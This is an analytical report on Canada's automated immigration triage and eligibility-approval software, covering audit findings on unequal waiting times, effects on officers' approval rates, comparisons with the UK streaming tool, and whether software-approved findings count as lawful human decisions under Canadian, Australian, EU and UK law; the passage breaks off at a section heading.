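The most alarming result was that the tool sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to officers for a full assessment, and these applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. Jenny Kwan, a member of Parliament, told the House of Commons that AI tools "discriminately double wait times for Haitian citizens". In the audit, however, applications that officers assessed in full took on average only 23 per cent longer than automatically approved ones. If Haitians waited twice the average, most of their extra wait had some cause other than being sent to an officer, unless a full assessment slowed their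 files far more than other people's. The auditors accepted that conditions in an applicant's country may make a file more complex, but found that IRCC had not examined how much of the delay this explained.

### Waiting times since the audit

IRCC agreed to examine the difference in waiting times and reduce it where possible. In its action plan, IRCC (2023) promised a recurring report on processing times for both groups by January 2024. If extra staff could narrow the gap, IRCC would draw up a plan by April 2024 and carry out any further action by April 2025.

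The department also warned that waits would never be equal, because the applications left to officers often need more documents or checks with other agencies. In its *Responses to the OAG's Report on Permanent Residents* (2024), IRCC committed to moving staff to where they were needed after further analysis. Its eventual aim was to meet the same service standard whether or not software had approved an applicant's eligibility.

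Christiane Fox, then IRCC's deputy minister, was more optimistic before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts. "All people benefit from automation," she said, though she added that the department still had to demonstrate this (*PACP Committee Meeting*, 2023). IRCC does not appear to have published the recurring report or any newer comparison of the two groups. IRCC's *Response to Parliamentary Committees* lists its responses to more recent audits but contains no follow-up to this one.

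For visitor visas, the public can compare processing times by country but not by route. The table combines figures from CIC News' *How have IRCC’s processing times changed over the past year?* and Nairametrics' *Canada visitor visa processing time for Nigerians rises to 103 days* (2026).

| Applying from | June 2024 | About a year later | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 177 days | 100 days | 103 days |
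| Pakistan | 110 days | 27 days | 65 days |
| India | 44 days | 19 days | 29 days |
| Philippines | 21 days | 29 days | 24 days |
| United States | 27 days | 19 days | 18 days |

Nigerians may wait longer than Indians because the software approves fewer of them, because the office handling their files is understaffed, or because their applications need more checks. The table does not show how much each cause contributes. But Pakistan's wait fell by three-quarters and then more than doubled while the software covered applicants from every country, which suggests that the software is not the only important cause.

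Automation has not guaranteed short waits elsewhere either. Nairametrics gives an estimated wait of 357 days for a visitor record, even though software has been able to approve eligibility in that programme since October 2022. Study-permit extensions took an average of 162 days when Immigration News Canada reported on the new eligibility model in late 2025, but the estimate is now about eight weeks. If IRCC has put the model into use, it may have helped, but a fall in applications could also have shortened the wait.

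The department's overall backlog is even less informative. *Canada's immigration backlog drops to 1.5 mn applications in Sept* (Kumar, 2026) reports that IRCC had about 1.51 million applications awaiting a decision at the end of September, 35,180 fewer than a month earlier. That total could fall while complex files waited longer if IRCC finished enough simple ones.

### The approval rate in the remaining pile

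Officers might also treat the remaining applicants more harshly. A drop in officers' approval rate after IRCC introduces a tool would not prove this, because the rate can drop without any officer becoming stricter.

Suppose, with invented figures, that officers decide 1,000 visitor-visa applications in full before the software exists.

| Applicants | Applications | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
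| Returning visitors | 500 | 495 | 99% |
| First-time visitors | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 795 | 79.5% |

The software then takes over the eligibility decision for the returning visitors. Officers now assess eligibility only for the first-time visitors, apply the same standard, and approve the same 300. Their approval rate on the files they assess in full falls from 79.5 to 60 per cent, but every first-time visitor gets the same decision as before.

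If officers used to approve a share *A* of all applications, and the software takes a share *s* of them, of which officers used to approve a share *a*, then the approval rate for the rest is

(*A* − *s* × *a*) ÷ (1 − *s*).

Here that is (0.795 − 0.5 × 0.99) ÷ 0.5, or 60 per cent. Officers will appear harsher as the software removes more of the easy approvals.

IRCC could check whether officers have become stricter by running its current rules on applications that officers decided before the launch. It could pick out the ones that the software would have left to officers and compare their approval rate with the rate for such applications now. If both rates are 60 per cent, officers have not become stricter. If the rate has fallen from 60 to 52 per cent, something has changed, although the cause could be government policy rather than officers' suspicion of the remaining files.

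Published refusal rates have risen sharply, but they do not allow this comparison. Singh reports in India's *Business Standard*, citing data that the *Toronto Star* obtained, that IRCC refused 35 per cent of temporary-residence applications in 2023 and 50 per cent in 2024. For visitor visas, the 2024 figure was 54 per cent. Removing easy approvals raises the refusal rate among the files left for officers, but it cannot explain this rise, because the totals also include the automatically approved applications. Either officers applied stricter standards, or weaker applications came in.

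Some lawyers suspect that the tools contributed to the decline in approval rates. Djamalova, in *IRCC refusal rates rising in 2025*, gives rates for January to April 2025 of 32 per cent for study permits and 49 per cent for work-permit extensions. She attributes the decline to policies that favour economic immigration and to greater use of AI. Automatic approval is an unlikely cause of the study-permit figure, since IRCC's software does not approve eligibility for a first study permit. Moving2Canada's *Canadian immigration approval rates January July 2025*, which covers a later release of the same data, describes tighter scrutiny by IRCC in certain categories, which would lower approval rates with or without software.

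### Whether officers distrust the remaining files

In its reply to the audit, IRCC gives innocent reasons why a file might need a full assessment. A spouse may have left out information that the tool needs, or sent a birth or marriage certificate from a region whose documents the department rarely sees. An applicant may also have dependent children, in which case an officer has to check custody rights and the children's safety. None of this counts against the applicant, and IRCC's training and neutral labels are supposed to keep officers from thinking that it does.

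For work permits inside Canada, however, IRCC tells officers that the triage groups indicate nothing about risk, but it uses known admissibility concerns to form them. The groups therefore probably differ in risk on average, and an experienced officer may well notice the difference.

Even if the officer is right about the group, it would usually be a mistake to hold the lack of automatic approval against an individual applicant, because the officer can normally see whatever kept the software from approving her. If the software did not approve a first-time visitor because she had never been to Canada, the officer can see that in her file. Treating the lack of approval as a further point against her would count the same fact twice.

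The effect could be large. In the invented example, the odds of approval across all 1,000 applications are 795 to 205, or about 3.9 to 1. For first-time visitors, they are 300 to 200, or 1.5 to 1. Having no earlier visit therefore multiplies the odds by about 0.39. An officer who applied that reduction again, because the software had not approved the file, would lower the odds to 0.58 to 1. The approval rate for first-time visitors would then fall from 60 to 37 per cent.

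Officers could reasonably take the software's result into account if it drew on something they could not see, such as a pattern across thousands of files, though doing so would still go against their training.

There is little evidence on how often officers make this mistake. Most research on labels, including the Dutch experiments on automation bias, tests how people respond to a score or a recommendation. A visa officer reviewing a remaining file receives no prediction and can at most infer that the software did not approve it. That inference probably influences the officer less than a warning would.

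The remaining applicants might even benefit. An officer who no longer has to assess hundreds of returning tourists could spend more time on a complicated file, and might find a letter from a relative that explains an unusual bank deposit.

IRCC could test which effect is larger by giving copies of the same remaining files to two groups of officers. It would tell one group that software had already removed the routine applications, and let the other believe nobody had sorted the files. A lower approval rate in the first group would be good evidence that officers hold the lack of automatic approval against applicants.

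### Who can reach the fast route

Britain abandoned a visa-sorting tool in 2020 after campaigners accused it of discriminating by nationality. The Home Office used the "streaming tool" to rate visa applications red, amber or green for risk. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, an account from the challengers' barristers, people with "suspect" nationalities received higher risk scores. Officials approached their applications with more scepticism, took longer over them and were much more likely to refuse them.

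The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with help from Foxglove, which campaigns on the use of technology. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that the charity argued the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act 2010 and irrational under common law.

Before the case reached a hearing, the Home Office's lawyers said in a letter of 3 August 2020 that it would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. According to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* (2020), the department promised to assess the effects on equality and data protection and to finish the redesign by 30 October. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* adds that the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, pledged a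 full review that would cover "unconscious bias".

The government did not concede that the tool was unlawful. Computer Weekly quotes the lawyers' statement that the redesign did not mean the Home Secretary accepted the allegations, and Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020) reports a public statement to the same effect. No court ruled on the case, so it did not establish that the tool had discriminated or that sorting visa applications by nationality is unlawful.

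The British tool flagged some applications to officials as risky and could not approve any. IRCC's visitor-visa model, by contrast, can approve eligibility, and it sorts the remaining files by complexity instead of risk. A British official could have seen a warning about a Nigerian applicant, but a Canadian officer would receive no such warning from the visitor-visa model.

The speed of the fast route is a closer parallel. A critic quoted by Statewatch complained that "People from rich white countries get 'Speedy Boarding'" while poorer people of colour went to the back of the queue. Canada's fast route does not follow that pattern exactly, since Indian as well as South Korean spouses received automatic approvals at higher rates in the 2023 audit. But hardly any Haitian spouses could use it. For visitor visas, the software covered only China and India for almost four years, so access depended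 openly on the country. IRCC had practical reasons for starting there, but a tourist from Ghana could not get an automatic approval during those years, however strong the application.

Rules that never mention nationality can also affect nationalities unequally. If software leaves unfamiliar marriage certificates to an officer, couples from countries that send few people to Canada will be approved automatically less often. The officer's check is sensible, but even couples with genuine certificates wait longer, for a reason unrelated to their conduct.

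Rules that favour people with past approvals, as IRCC's do for some visitor visas, similarly let old decisions affect new ones. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two countries applied five years ago, and all of them would have gone home on time. Officers approved 900 from one country and 500 from the other. If everyone applies again, the rule favours 900 people from the first country but only 500 from the second. The software treats any two people with the same record alike, but 400 more people from the second country are at a disadvantage because officers wrongly refused them five years ago.

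A past visit is still good evidence when the visitor went home on time, and IRCC should not ignore it. But people it refused never had the chance to supply that evidence. The department could partly correct for this by looking for other reliable signs that someone will leave, and checking whether officers who assess first-time applicants in full approve similar people from different countries at similar rates.

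The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2023) called on IRCC to make sure its tools were not contributing to unequal outcomes. Applicants cannot easily raise the problem themselves. Immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari told New Canadian Media that there is "no formal mechanism" for challenging a triage classification. IRCC could publish, for each nationality, the share of applications its software approves and the average wait on each route. Outsiders could then see whether the gap the auditors found in 2022 has closed.

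## Is a decision the officer signs a human decision in law?

A visitor visa is issued under an officer's authority even if the officer never considered whether the visitor would go home. Whether that is lawful depends mainly on two provisions of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, one that gives the decision to an officer and another that lets officers use automated systems. No court appears to have decided how the two provisions apply together when software approves eligibility.

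### What the Act requires of the officer

Section 11(1) of Canada's *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2001) covers people who apply before coming to Canada. It allows IRCC to issue a visa if, after an examination, "the officer is satisfied" that the applicant "is not inadmissible and meets the requirements of this Act". IRCC has separated these two findings, but the section gives both to the same officer. An officer who is satisfied only that the teacher from Chengdu is not barred from Canada therefore seems to have made just one of them.

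Parliament added the other provision, section 186.1, in 2015. In the Government of Canada's June 2026 consolidation of the Act, subsection (5) allows an officer to use an automated system "to make a decision or determination" if the Minister has made the system available.

That could mean that the officer uses the software to reach her own conclusion, much as she might use a database. It could also mean that the software's finding replaces the officer's satisfaction that this applicant is eligible, so that nobody has to think about the question.

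The wording gives some support to the reading that a system's finding can replace an officer's. Subsection (3) already lets officers use electronic means in their work, so subsection (5) would add little if it only let them consult software. Subsection (5) also refers to using a system to make a decision, not just to prepare one. IRCC's handling of electronic travel authorizations fits this reading too. The Act says that an officer determines whether those applicants meet its requirements, yet IRCC's software approves some of them with no officer involved. If the software's finding could not replace an officer's, those authorizations would be unlawful. But this practice shows only how IRCC reads the Act, and IRCC could be wrong.

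Other parts of the text favour the instrument reading. The system must be one that an officer uses. Subsection (5) begins with "For greater certainty", a phrase that drafters normally use to confirm what the law already allows. That phrase would be an odd way to remove a requirement as basic as the officer's satisfaction. When Parliament amended section 11 in the same 2015 statute, it left the words "the officer is satisfied" in place.

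If the software is an instrument, it is unclear who uses it. The officer who signs a Tier 1 visa does not run the model or know its rules. The user could instead be the Director General who approved the pilot's officer rules and was the decision-maker of record for its eligibility approvals. The signing officer would then be responsible only for admissibility. Section 11 refers to "the officer", but under federal law the singular generally includes the plural, so two officers could perhaps share the task.

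But the Director General was satisfied with a set of rules, while section 11 requires an officer to be satisfied about a particular foreign national. The argument works only if approving a rule in advance counts as being satisfied about everyone it later covers.

A simpler defence is that officers may rely on work they did not do themselves. An officer can accept a doctor's report without repeating the examination. Likewise, if she knows that the software approves only the kinds of applicants who nearly always got visas in the past, she could treat its approval as good enough evidence and be satisfied on that basis. This fits comfortably with subsection (5), because the officer has used an automated system to make up her mind.

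It fits less well if the officer never considers eligibility because she received the file for an admissibility check. Her signature would look the same whether or not she had considered it. IRCC could remove much of the doubt by having officers confirm, when they sign, that they accept the eligibility finding. This would strengthen its legal position, though officers could confirm the finding without reading any more than they do now.

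Tao also considers it open to argument whether section 186.1 covers IRCC's machine-learning models, because Parliament passed the section before IRCC built them. This seems a weaker objection, since the section's phrase "an electronic system, including an automated system" is broad enough to include software that did not exist in 2015. The live model's fixed rules fit those words easily.

Tao's objection that the Act says too little about the officer's role is stronger. Section 186.3 allows the government to make regulations on the technology and the standards it must meet, but according to Tao, the government has not proposed any on how officers should use automated systems. He reports that the Canadian Bar Association asked in May 2025 for provisions on automated decisions, including review by a person. Without such provisions, a court would have to work out what "used by an officer" requires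 from very few words.

### Delegation

One long-standing rule of administrative law is that a person to whom Parliament gives a power must exercise it personally unless the law allows them to delegate it. If the signing officer has handed the eligibility decision over to software, IRCC needs legal authority for that.

The Act's ordinary delegation rules do not give software the authority to make decisions. Under section 6, in the Government of Canada's consolidation, the Minister may designate "any persons or class of persons" as officers and may authorize "a person" in writing to exercise ministerial powers. Software is not a person, so the Minister cannot make it an officer. Its authority has to come from section 186.1, which again raises the question of whether an officer is really using the software.

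IRCC's 2025 ministerial binder explains that a formal instrument specifies which officials may exercise which powers. Shank (2026) reports in *Canada restructures delegation of authority to immigration officers* that the version that took effect on 15 December 2025 delegates 189 powers to officials and keeps 15 for the Minister. It also lets lower-level officers confirm that a refugee claim is eligible, but only higher-level officers may decide that one is ineligible. Eligibility means something different for refugee claims, but as in IRCC's defence of its software, a favourable finding requires less authority than an unfavourable one. The lower-level officers are still people designated by the Minister.

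An automatic approval is easiest to defend against this rule if an officer knowingly adopts it. If the officer never considers the approval, IRCC has to argue on grounds other than the signature, either that the Director General made the finding through the software or that section 186.1 lets the software make it. Both arguments are plausible.

### Whoever hears must decide

Under another rule, whoever decides a case must have heard it. In *Consolidated-Bathurst* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada held that this rule allowed members of a labour board who had heard a case to discuss it with colleagues who had not, provided that the colleagues did not reassess the facts and the parties could respond to any new argument.

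Visa applicants seldom get a hearing, so being heard usually means that the decision-maker considers what they filed. In a Tier 1 case, the software has processed some of the teacher's information, and the officer who issues the visa may not have read her letter about selling her flat. If the rule were applied literally, the eligibility decision would break it.

But the rule protects people from losing because the decision-maker missed their evidence, and the teacher has won on eligibility. If the officer reads her letter and overturns the approval, the same person has considered her evidence and decided the point. The rule would matter more if an officer refused her based on someone else's summary of her documents. That could happen with a spreadsheet like Chinook's, whether or not software had approved anyone.

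The same difficulty arises when two officers divide a file. If one assesses eligibility and the other checks admissibility and signs, the second might never read the evidence on eligibility. A court that objected to this when software assessed eligibility would have to explain why it was acceptable when an officer did. The reason might be that an officer, unlike software, can be satisfied about an individual.

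According to Law360 Canada's *When AI starts making administrative decisions*, it is largely unresolved whether procedural fairness requires a human member of a tribunal to arrive at the decision, and how far a tribunal may delegate decisions to AI.

### Fettering discretion

Officials may follow guidelines, but they may not fetter their discretion, which means treating the guidelines as so binding that they refuse to consider an unusual case. The journal article *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* argues that an algorithm exercises no discretion of its own. It warns that the algorithm may change relations between the people around it, so that they no longer exercise the discretion the legislature expected of them.

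IRCC's model applies its rules without exception. Everyone who reaches a Tier 1 leaf gets an eligibility approval, including the teacher who has sold her flat, unless another rule removes the file first. The officer's power to overturn the approval keeps the process flexible. If IRCC told officers never to use that power, it would clearly be fettering their discretion. It is less clear whether their discretion is fettered if they are free to use the power but have neither the time nor a reason to.

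Eligibility is also mostly a judgement about facts, so the officer has less discretion to fetter. Under the regulations, an officer "shall issue" a work permit once the requirements are established. An officer who accepts a faulty finding has probably failed to make the necessary judgement, which is a different error from applying a policy too rigidly.

The Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024) shows how much evidence a fettering argument needs. An officer using Chinook refused Fatemah Mehrara a study permit and her son a visa. Mehrara and her son argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, relying partly on their calculation of how little time the officer had to read the file.

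Justice Battista called their concerns "speculative". The calculation relied on untested assumptions, and the government disputed it. He also refused to abandon the long-standing presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence. However, he set the refusals aside because the officer's reasons did not properly address Mehrara's plans.

That presumption would help IRCC if somebody challenged an automatic approval, but it would be easier to rebut than in Mehrara's case. Mehrara had to infer from timings and a software manual that the officer had not read everything. Someone challenging an automatic approval could quote IRCC's statement that software approves eligibility and cite the pilot's 52-second average for Tier 1 files. The court could still accept that the officer was entitled to rely on the software, but it would be strange to presume that she had reassessed the evidence herself.

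### What *Haghshenas* decided

IRCC's best-known court victory on this subject is the Federal Court's decision in *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023). Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen, wanted to start a business in Canada installing and servicing elevators and escalators. An officer in Ankara refused him a work permit in March 2022. In the notes, the officer criticized his business plan for projecting more than $540,000 in first-year profits without evidence of any clients, and for omitting the cost of a warehouse.

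Haghshenas argued that the decision was based on artificial intelligence, namely Chinook. Justice Brown found that an officer had made it. He accepted that the decision had "input assembled by artificial intelligence", but held that the court's task was to determine from the record and the decision whether the decision was reasonable, and that doing otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

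The judge later gave two reasons why the use of AI was irrelevant: an officer had made the decision, and judicial review is concerned with whether the decision was fair and reasonable. The first reason is a finding of fact about one file, and the officer's notes supported it well, because someone had evidently thought about elevators, clients and warehouses. When software approves eligibility, the point in dispute is whether an officer made the eligibility finding.

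The case also can't settle this question because it concerned Chinook, a different kind of software. According to Prehar, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook works, and the government did not rebut what Haghshenas said about it. In *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, IRCC complained that several judgments had linked Chinook to AI, then cited *Haghshenas* as confirming that an officer's use of Chinook is irrelevant.

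If IRCC's description of Chinook is right, the court in *Haghshenas* mistook a display tool for artificial intelligence. In *Mehrara*, with much fuller evidence, the Federal Court described Chinook as "in essence an information management system" that does not characterize the evidence in a way that influences decisions. The eligibility model does more than manage information, and Prehar calls automatic eligibility approval an interim decision that forms part of the officer's eventual decision.

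Later cases have taken the same approach. In *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, Karas and Asadi (2026) read *Haghshenas* as rejecting a general objection to Chinook while leaving technology open to scrutiny. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had led the officer to overlook anything important. In *Khosravi* (2023), the court set aside a refusal because the officer had not properly considered the applicant's study plan. The judge did not know whether Chinook was to blame, but warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision" of the application. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes a more recent case in which the court again dismissed concerns about Chinook as speculation without "clear evidence".

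*Khosravi* comes closest to addressing automatic approvals, because the judge held that using such tools does not relieve officers of the duty "to fully consider an application". Read literally, that would require an officer to consider eligibility on every file. But the judge was explaining why an officer could not refuse a student without addressing her plans, and he had no reason to consider whether software could make a favourable finding in an officer's place.

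According to *AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026), *Haghshenas* is still the leading authority. No appeal court has reviewed it. In immigration cases, a party can normally reach the Federal Court of Appeal only if the first judge certifies a question of general importance, and neither side in *Haghshenas* proposed one. Prehar suspects that the government chose *Haghshenas* as a test case after settling many other challenges to Chinook, and expects a judge to certify a question about AI eventually.

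*Haghshenas* protects IRCC in the lawsuits it is most likely to face. If an officer refuses the teacher's visa because of a criminal conviction, or overturns her eligibility approval after reading her letter, the officer has made the finding that harms her. She could challenge that finding as unfair or unreasonable, but she could not easily argue that software had made it. If she gets the visa, she has no reason to sue. The judgment therefore does little to establish that an eligibility approval becomes a human decision when an officer signs the visa.

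### *Pintarich* and the need for a mental process

Australian judges have considered the more basic question of whether a decision exists if nobody thought about it. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. In December 2014, a tax officer entered some details into a template for bulk letters and sent the resulting letter without reading it. It said the office would accept a payment of A$839,115.43 by the end of January, and that this amount included interest.

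Pintarich paid on time. He had good reason to think that the debt was settled, since the sum was about A$318,000 less than the amount on his last statement. But in May 2016, the office decided to cancel only a very small part of the interest.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the letter naturally meant the payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against Pintarich, holding that making a decision generally involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and expressing it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but the tax officer had not reached any conclusion about the interest. He had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel that much interest. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018).

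Justice Kerr, who dissented, pointed out that people can make decisions without explicit mental engagement, and can make decisions they did not intend. Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* summarizes his concern that officials could disown what they had put in writing by saying they had been thinking something else. He also found it artificial that the tax office could treat the letter's payment arrangement as binding but not its cancellation of interest.

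Unlike the tax officer, an IRCC officer who signs a visa intends to issue it. She has considered whether the teacher should get a visa, even if she has considered only part of what the Act requires. The visa as a whole therefore probably meets the majority's test.

The result could be different if the test applied to each finding separately. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the judge who first heard the case looked for signs of deliberation, assessment or analysis by the authorized officer. A Tier 1 file might contain no such signs for the eligibility finding.

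A stricter requirement of human thought might not help applicants. Pintarich lost a favourable answer because no human had decided to give it to him. The Australian Lawyers Alliance's *Computer generated letters and the law* (2019) warns that computer-generated letters could be unreliable for this reason. If Canadian courts applied the same approach to each part of a visa decision, IRCC could try to disown a favourable eligibility finding by arguing that no officer had made it.

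Section 186.1 makes that unlikely, because it expressly allows automated systems to be used in making determinations. Australia's Migration Act is clearer still, because it treats a decision made by an authorized computer program as the minister's own, so nobody has to look for a mental process. Canada's Act has no such clause for officers, so it matters who is using the system.

Pintarich also argued that the tax office, having cancelled the interest once, had no power to decide the matter again. An applicant could try the same argument if an officer overturned their eligibility approval. If the software had already made a complete determination under the Act, it is unclear what power the officer would have to replace it.

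IRCC could reply that the approval is provisional until the officer signs. That would explain the power to overturn it, but it would weaken the claim that software had already settled eligibility. If the finding becomes final only when the officer signs, section 11 seems to require the officer to be satisfied about eligibility at that moment. IRCC may not need that argument, though. Canadian courts apply the rule against reopening decisions less strictly to officials than to judges, so an officer might be able to revisit even a complete determination.

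### The European and British tests

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This rule and its British counterpart both offer a way to classify a decision that an officer signs, though neither was written with IRCC in mind.

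In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities warned organizations not to avoid Article 22 by adding a token human step. Oversight must be meaningful, so the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An IRCC officer has the authority and probably the competence, but if she checks only admissibility, she has not considered all the data relevant to eligibility.

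The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a poor rating for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The agency argued that it had only calculated a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the applicant could have been unable to find out how the score was calculated, because the lender made the decision but did not have that information.

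IRCC's arrangement has a similar gap, because the officer who makes the final decision does not know the software's rules. If she does not reassess eligibility, she relies entirely on the software's finding. In Bellissimo's figures for China, almost every automatic eligibility approval ended in a visa. Similarly, the German court that referred the *SCHUFA* case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every consumer-loan application. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the officer's signature would probably not stop the eligibility approval from counting as an automated decision.

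The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. IRCC's model does something close to profiling when it estimates whether an officer would approve an applicant.

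The Act does not define meaningful involvement any further, though ministers may make regulations about what counts. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the rules, has been revising its guidance to match them. Its earlier guidance required reviewers to assess the system's output for themselves and to have the authority to depart from it.

The answer could depend largely on what a British court treats as the decision. An officer who checks the teacher's admissibility and issues her visa is meaningfully involved in the visa decision as a whole, but not in the finding that she is eligible. *SCHUFA* supports looking at the eligibility finding separately. British courts do not have to follow European judgments from after the end of 2020, but they may take them into account.

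The tests differ most over an officer who deliberately relies on the software without reading the evidence.

| What the officer does about eligibility | Canada's section 11 | *Pintarich* majority | European and British tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the evidence and agrees with the software | Satisfied | Mental process on eligibility | Meaningful involvement |
| Knowingly accepts the approval without reading the evidence | Arguably satisfied | Probably a mental process | Probably not meaningful |
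| Never considers eligibility | Lawful only if the software, or the official who approved its rules, can supply the finding | None on eligibility, though the officer intends to issue the visa | Not meaningful for eligibility; arguable for the visa as a whole |

### Why it matters that the finding is favourable

Even if an approval is fully automated, the European and British safeguards apply only if its effects are significant. The wording of Article 22 does not limit this to harmful effects, and the European guidelines list both entitlement to a social benefit and denial of one as examples of legal effects. The EU's parallel law on police data does refer to an "adverse" legal effect, which suggests that the word was deliberately left out of Article 22. A visa changes what the teacher may lawfully do, so granting one could well count as a significant effect.

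An eligibility approval has less effect by itself, since an officer may still refuse the visa. Following *SCHUFA*, a court could treat the approval as significant because it contributes so strongly to the final result. That argument would be harder if the officer later found the applicant inadmissible, because the applicant would then have gained nothing from the approval.

The safeguards would also be of limited use to the teacher, because she got what she wanted. European law generally entitles people subject to these decisions to human intervention, a chance to give their point of view and a way to contest the result. British law provides similar rights and requires organizations to give people information about the decision, which the teacher might like to have.

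Applicants whose eligibility the software did not approve would struggle to use these rules, because an officer fully assesses their applications, which is the human involvement the law requires. They could argue that being sent to the slower route is itself an automated decision. A few extra days for a tourist would probably not be significant enough. A couple kept apart for months would have a stronger case if they could show that the sorting caused the delay.

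## What applicants must be told and allowed to answer

Canada's immigration statute gives applicants no right to an explanation of an automated decision, so what IRCC must tell them depends mainly on the common-law duty of procedural fairness. The leading case on what that duty requires is *Baker* (1999). Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen with four Canadian-born children, had stayed in Canada for years without permission and asked to remain on humanitarian grounds. The Supreme Court of Canada held that officials had to consider her evidence fully and fairly but did not have to give her an oral hearing. It weighed five factors that courts now apply to all kinds of administrative decisions.

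### The five factors applied to a visitor visa

| Factor | Visitor visa | Fairness owed |
|---|---|---|
| How closely the decision resembles a court's | An officer decides on paper, with no opposing party | Less |
| The statute, including any right of appeal | There is no appeal, which calls for more protection, but a refused applicant can apply again | Mixed |
| How much the decision matters to the person | Usually a missed trip, but sometimes a last visit to a dying relative | Usually less |
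| Legitimate expectations, created by official promises or regular practice | IRCC promises that only an officer can refuse, but not that the officer will give a warning first | Little more |
| The agency's own choice of procedure, and its expertise | The Act leaves most of the procedure to IRCC, which handles a very large number of applications | Less |

The list is open-ended and the factors have no fixed weights, but courts usually place the fairness owed to visitor visa applicants near the low end. The applicant has no right to enter Canada, has to prove that she qualifies, and can normally apply again with better evidence. IRCC must let her submit evidence and must consider it, but it doesn't have to interview her or show her a draft refusal.

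Tao argues that automation complicates this analysis. He compares a decision tree's yes-or-no answers to a judge allowing or dismissing a case. The comparison is weak, because trials have elaborate procedures to deal with disputed evidence and opposing parties, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't create. His point about expectations is better. People can hold IRCC only to promises they know about, so a department that discloses little about its software also limits what applicants can legitimately expect. Tao also asks why courts should defer to an agency's expertise if software has replaced some of it. IRCC could reply that its officers wrote some of the rules and reviewed the rest.

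Tao notes that in most recent judgments, courts assess whether the process was fair in all the circumstances rather than going through the factors one by one. In *Luk*, the Federal Court (2024) said that this ultimately depends on whether the applicant knew the case he had to meet and had "a full and fair chance to respond".

### When an officer must raise a concern first

An officer who thinks that a visitor has too little money or too few ties to home can generally refuse the visa without warning. The Federal Court explained in *Hassani* (2006) that officers usually need not give notice of a concern that arises directly from the legal requirements. The applicant already knows that she has to satisfy them. But fairness will often require a chance to respond if the officer doubts that the applicant's evidence is genuine, accurate or credible, or relies on important outside information that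 the applicant could not have known about.

The Federal Court's 2025 decision in *Pjetracaj* shows how much an applicant has to anticipate. Pal Pjetracaj, an Albanian, wanted to spend two or three weeks in Canada with his first grandchild. The officer noted that he had deposited US$10,000 the day before his bank produced the statement and had not shown where the money came from. The judge upheld the refusal. The visa office's checklist asked for three months of bank statements, and Pjetracaj had not followed it. He did not argue that the officer should have asked him about the deposit first. Under *Hassani*, that argument would have been difficult because the checklist had told him what to provide.

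If the officer had concluded that the statement was forged, the consequences would have been much worse, because the five-year bar for misrepresentation would have kept the applicant from simply applying again with better documents. Misrepresentation is also an accusation of dishonesty, which the applicant may be able to disprove with facts that only he knows. Courts therefore require more procedural fairness in such cases. IRCC normally sends a procedural fairness letter, which sets out the concern and gives the applicant time to answer before an officer decides.

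This difference lets officers avoid sending the letter. An officer who suspects a forgery can refuse on eligibility instead, writing only that the funds are insufficient. The applicant avoids the five-year bar but never gets to answer the suspicion. Lawyers call this a veiled credibility finding, and a court can set the refusal aside if it detects one. In *Mehrara*, the Federal Court (2024) found none, because nothing in the reasons suggested that the officer thought Fatemah Mehrara was being untruthful. The court also dismissed an application by a student who complained of an implicit credibility finding after an officer did not accept that the student had enough money and genuinely meant to study.

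Any of these outcomes can follow an automatic eligibility approval. How the approval affects what the applicant must be told depends on what the officer does next.

### Approved automatically and granted

If the teacher from Chengdu gets her visa, nobody has made a finding against her, so she has no case to meet. The common law then requires the decision-maker only to tell her the result.

The Treasury Board's Directive goes slightly further. According to Tao, it calls for a plain-language notice for systems rated low or medium impact and reserves fuller disclosure for higher ratings. IRCC gives general notice by publishing a list of its tools. The teacher can learn from that list only that software may have approved her eligibility.

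Arguably, she should get a notice of her own. At the airport, she will again have to satisfy an officer that she will leave on time. If she assumes that IRCC has read and accepted her letter about selling her flat, she may not bring the lease for her new one. A sentence telling her that no officer had assessed her eligibility would warn her to bring it. But the border officer makes a separate decision and can ask about her home, so the notice is easier to justify as good service than as a legal duty. No court appears to have decided whether a general notice is enough.

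### Approved automatically, then found inadmissible

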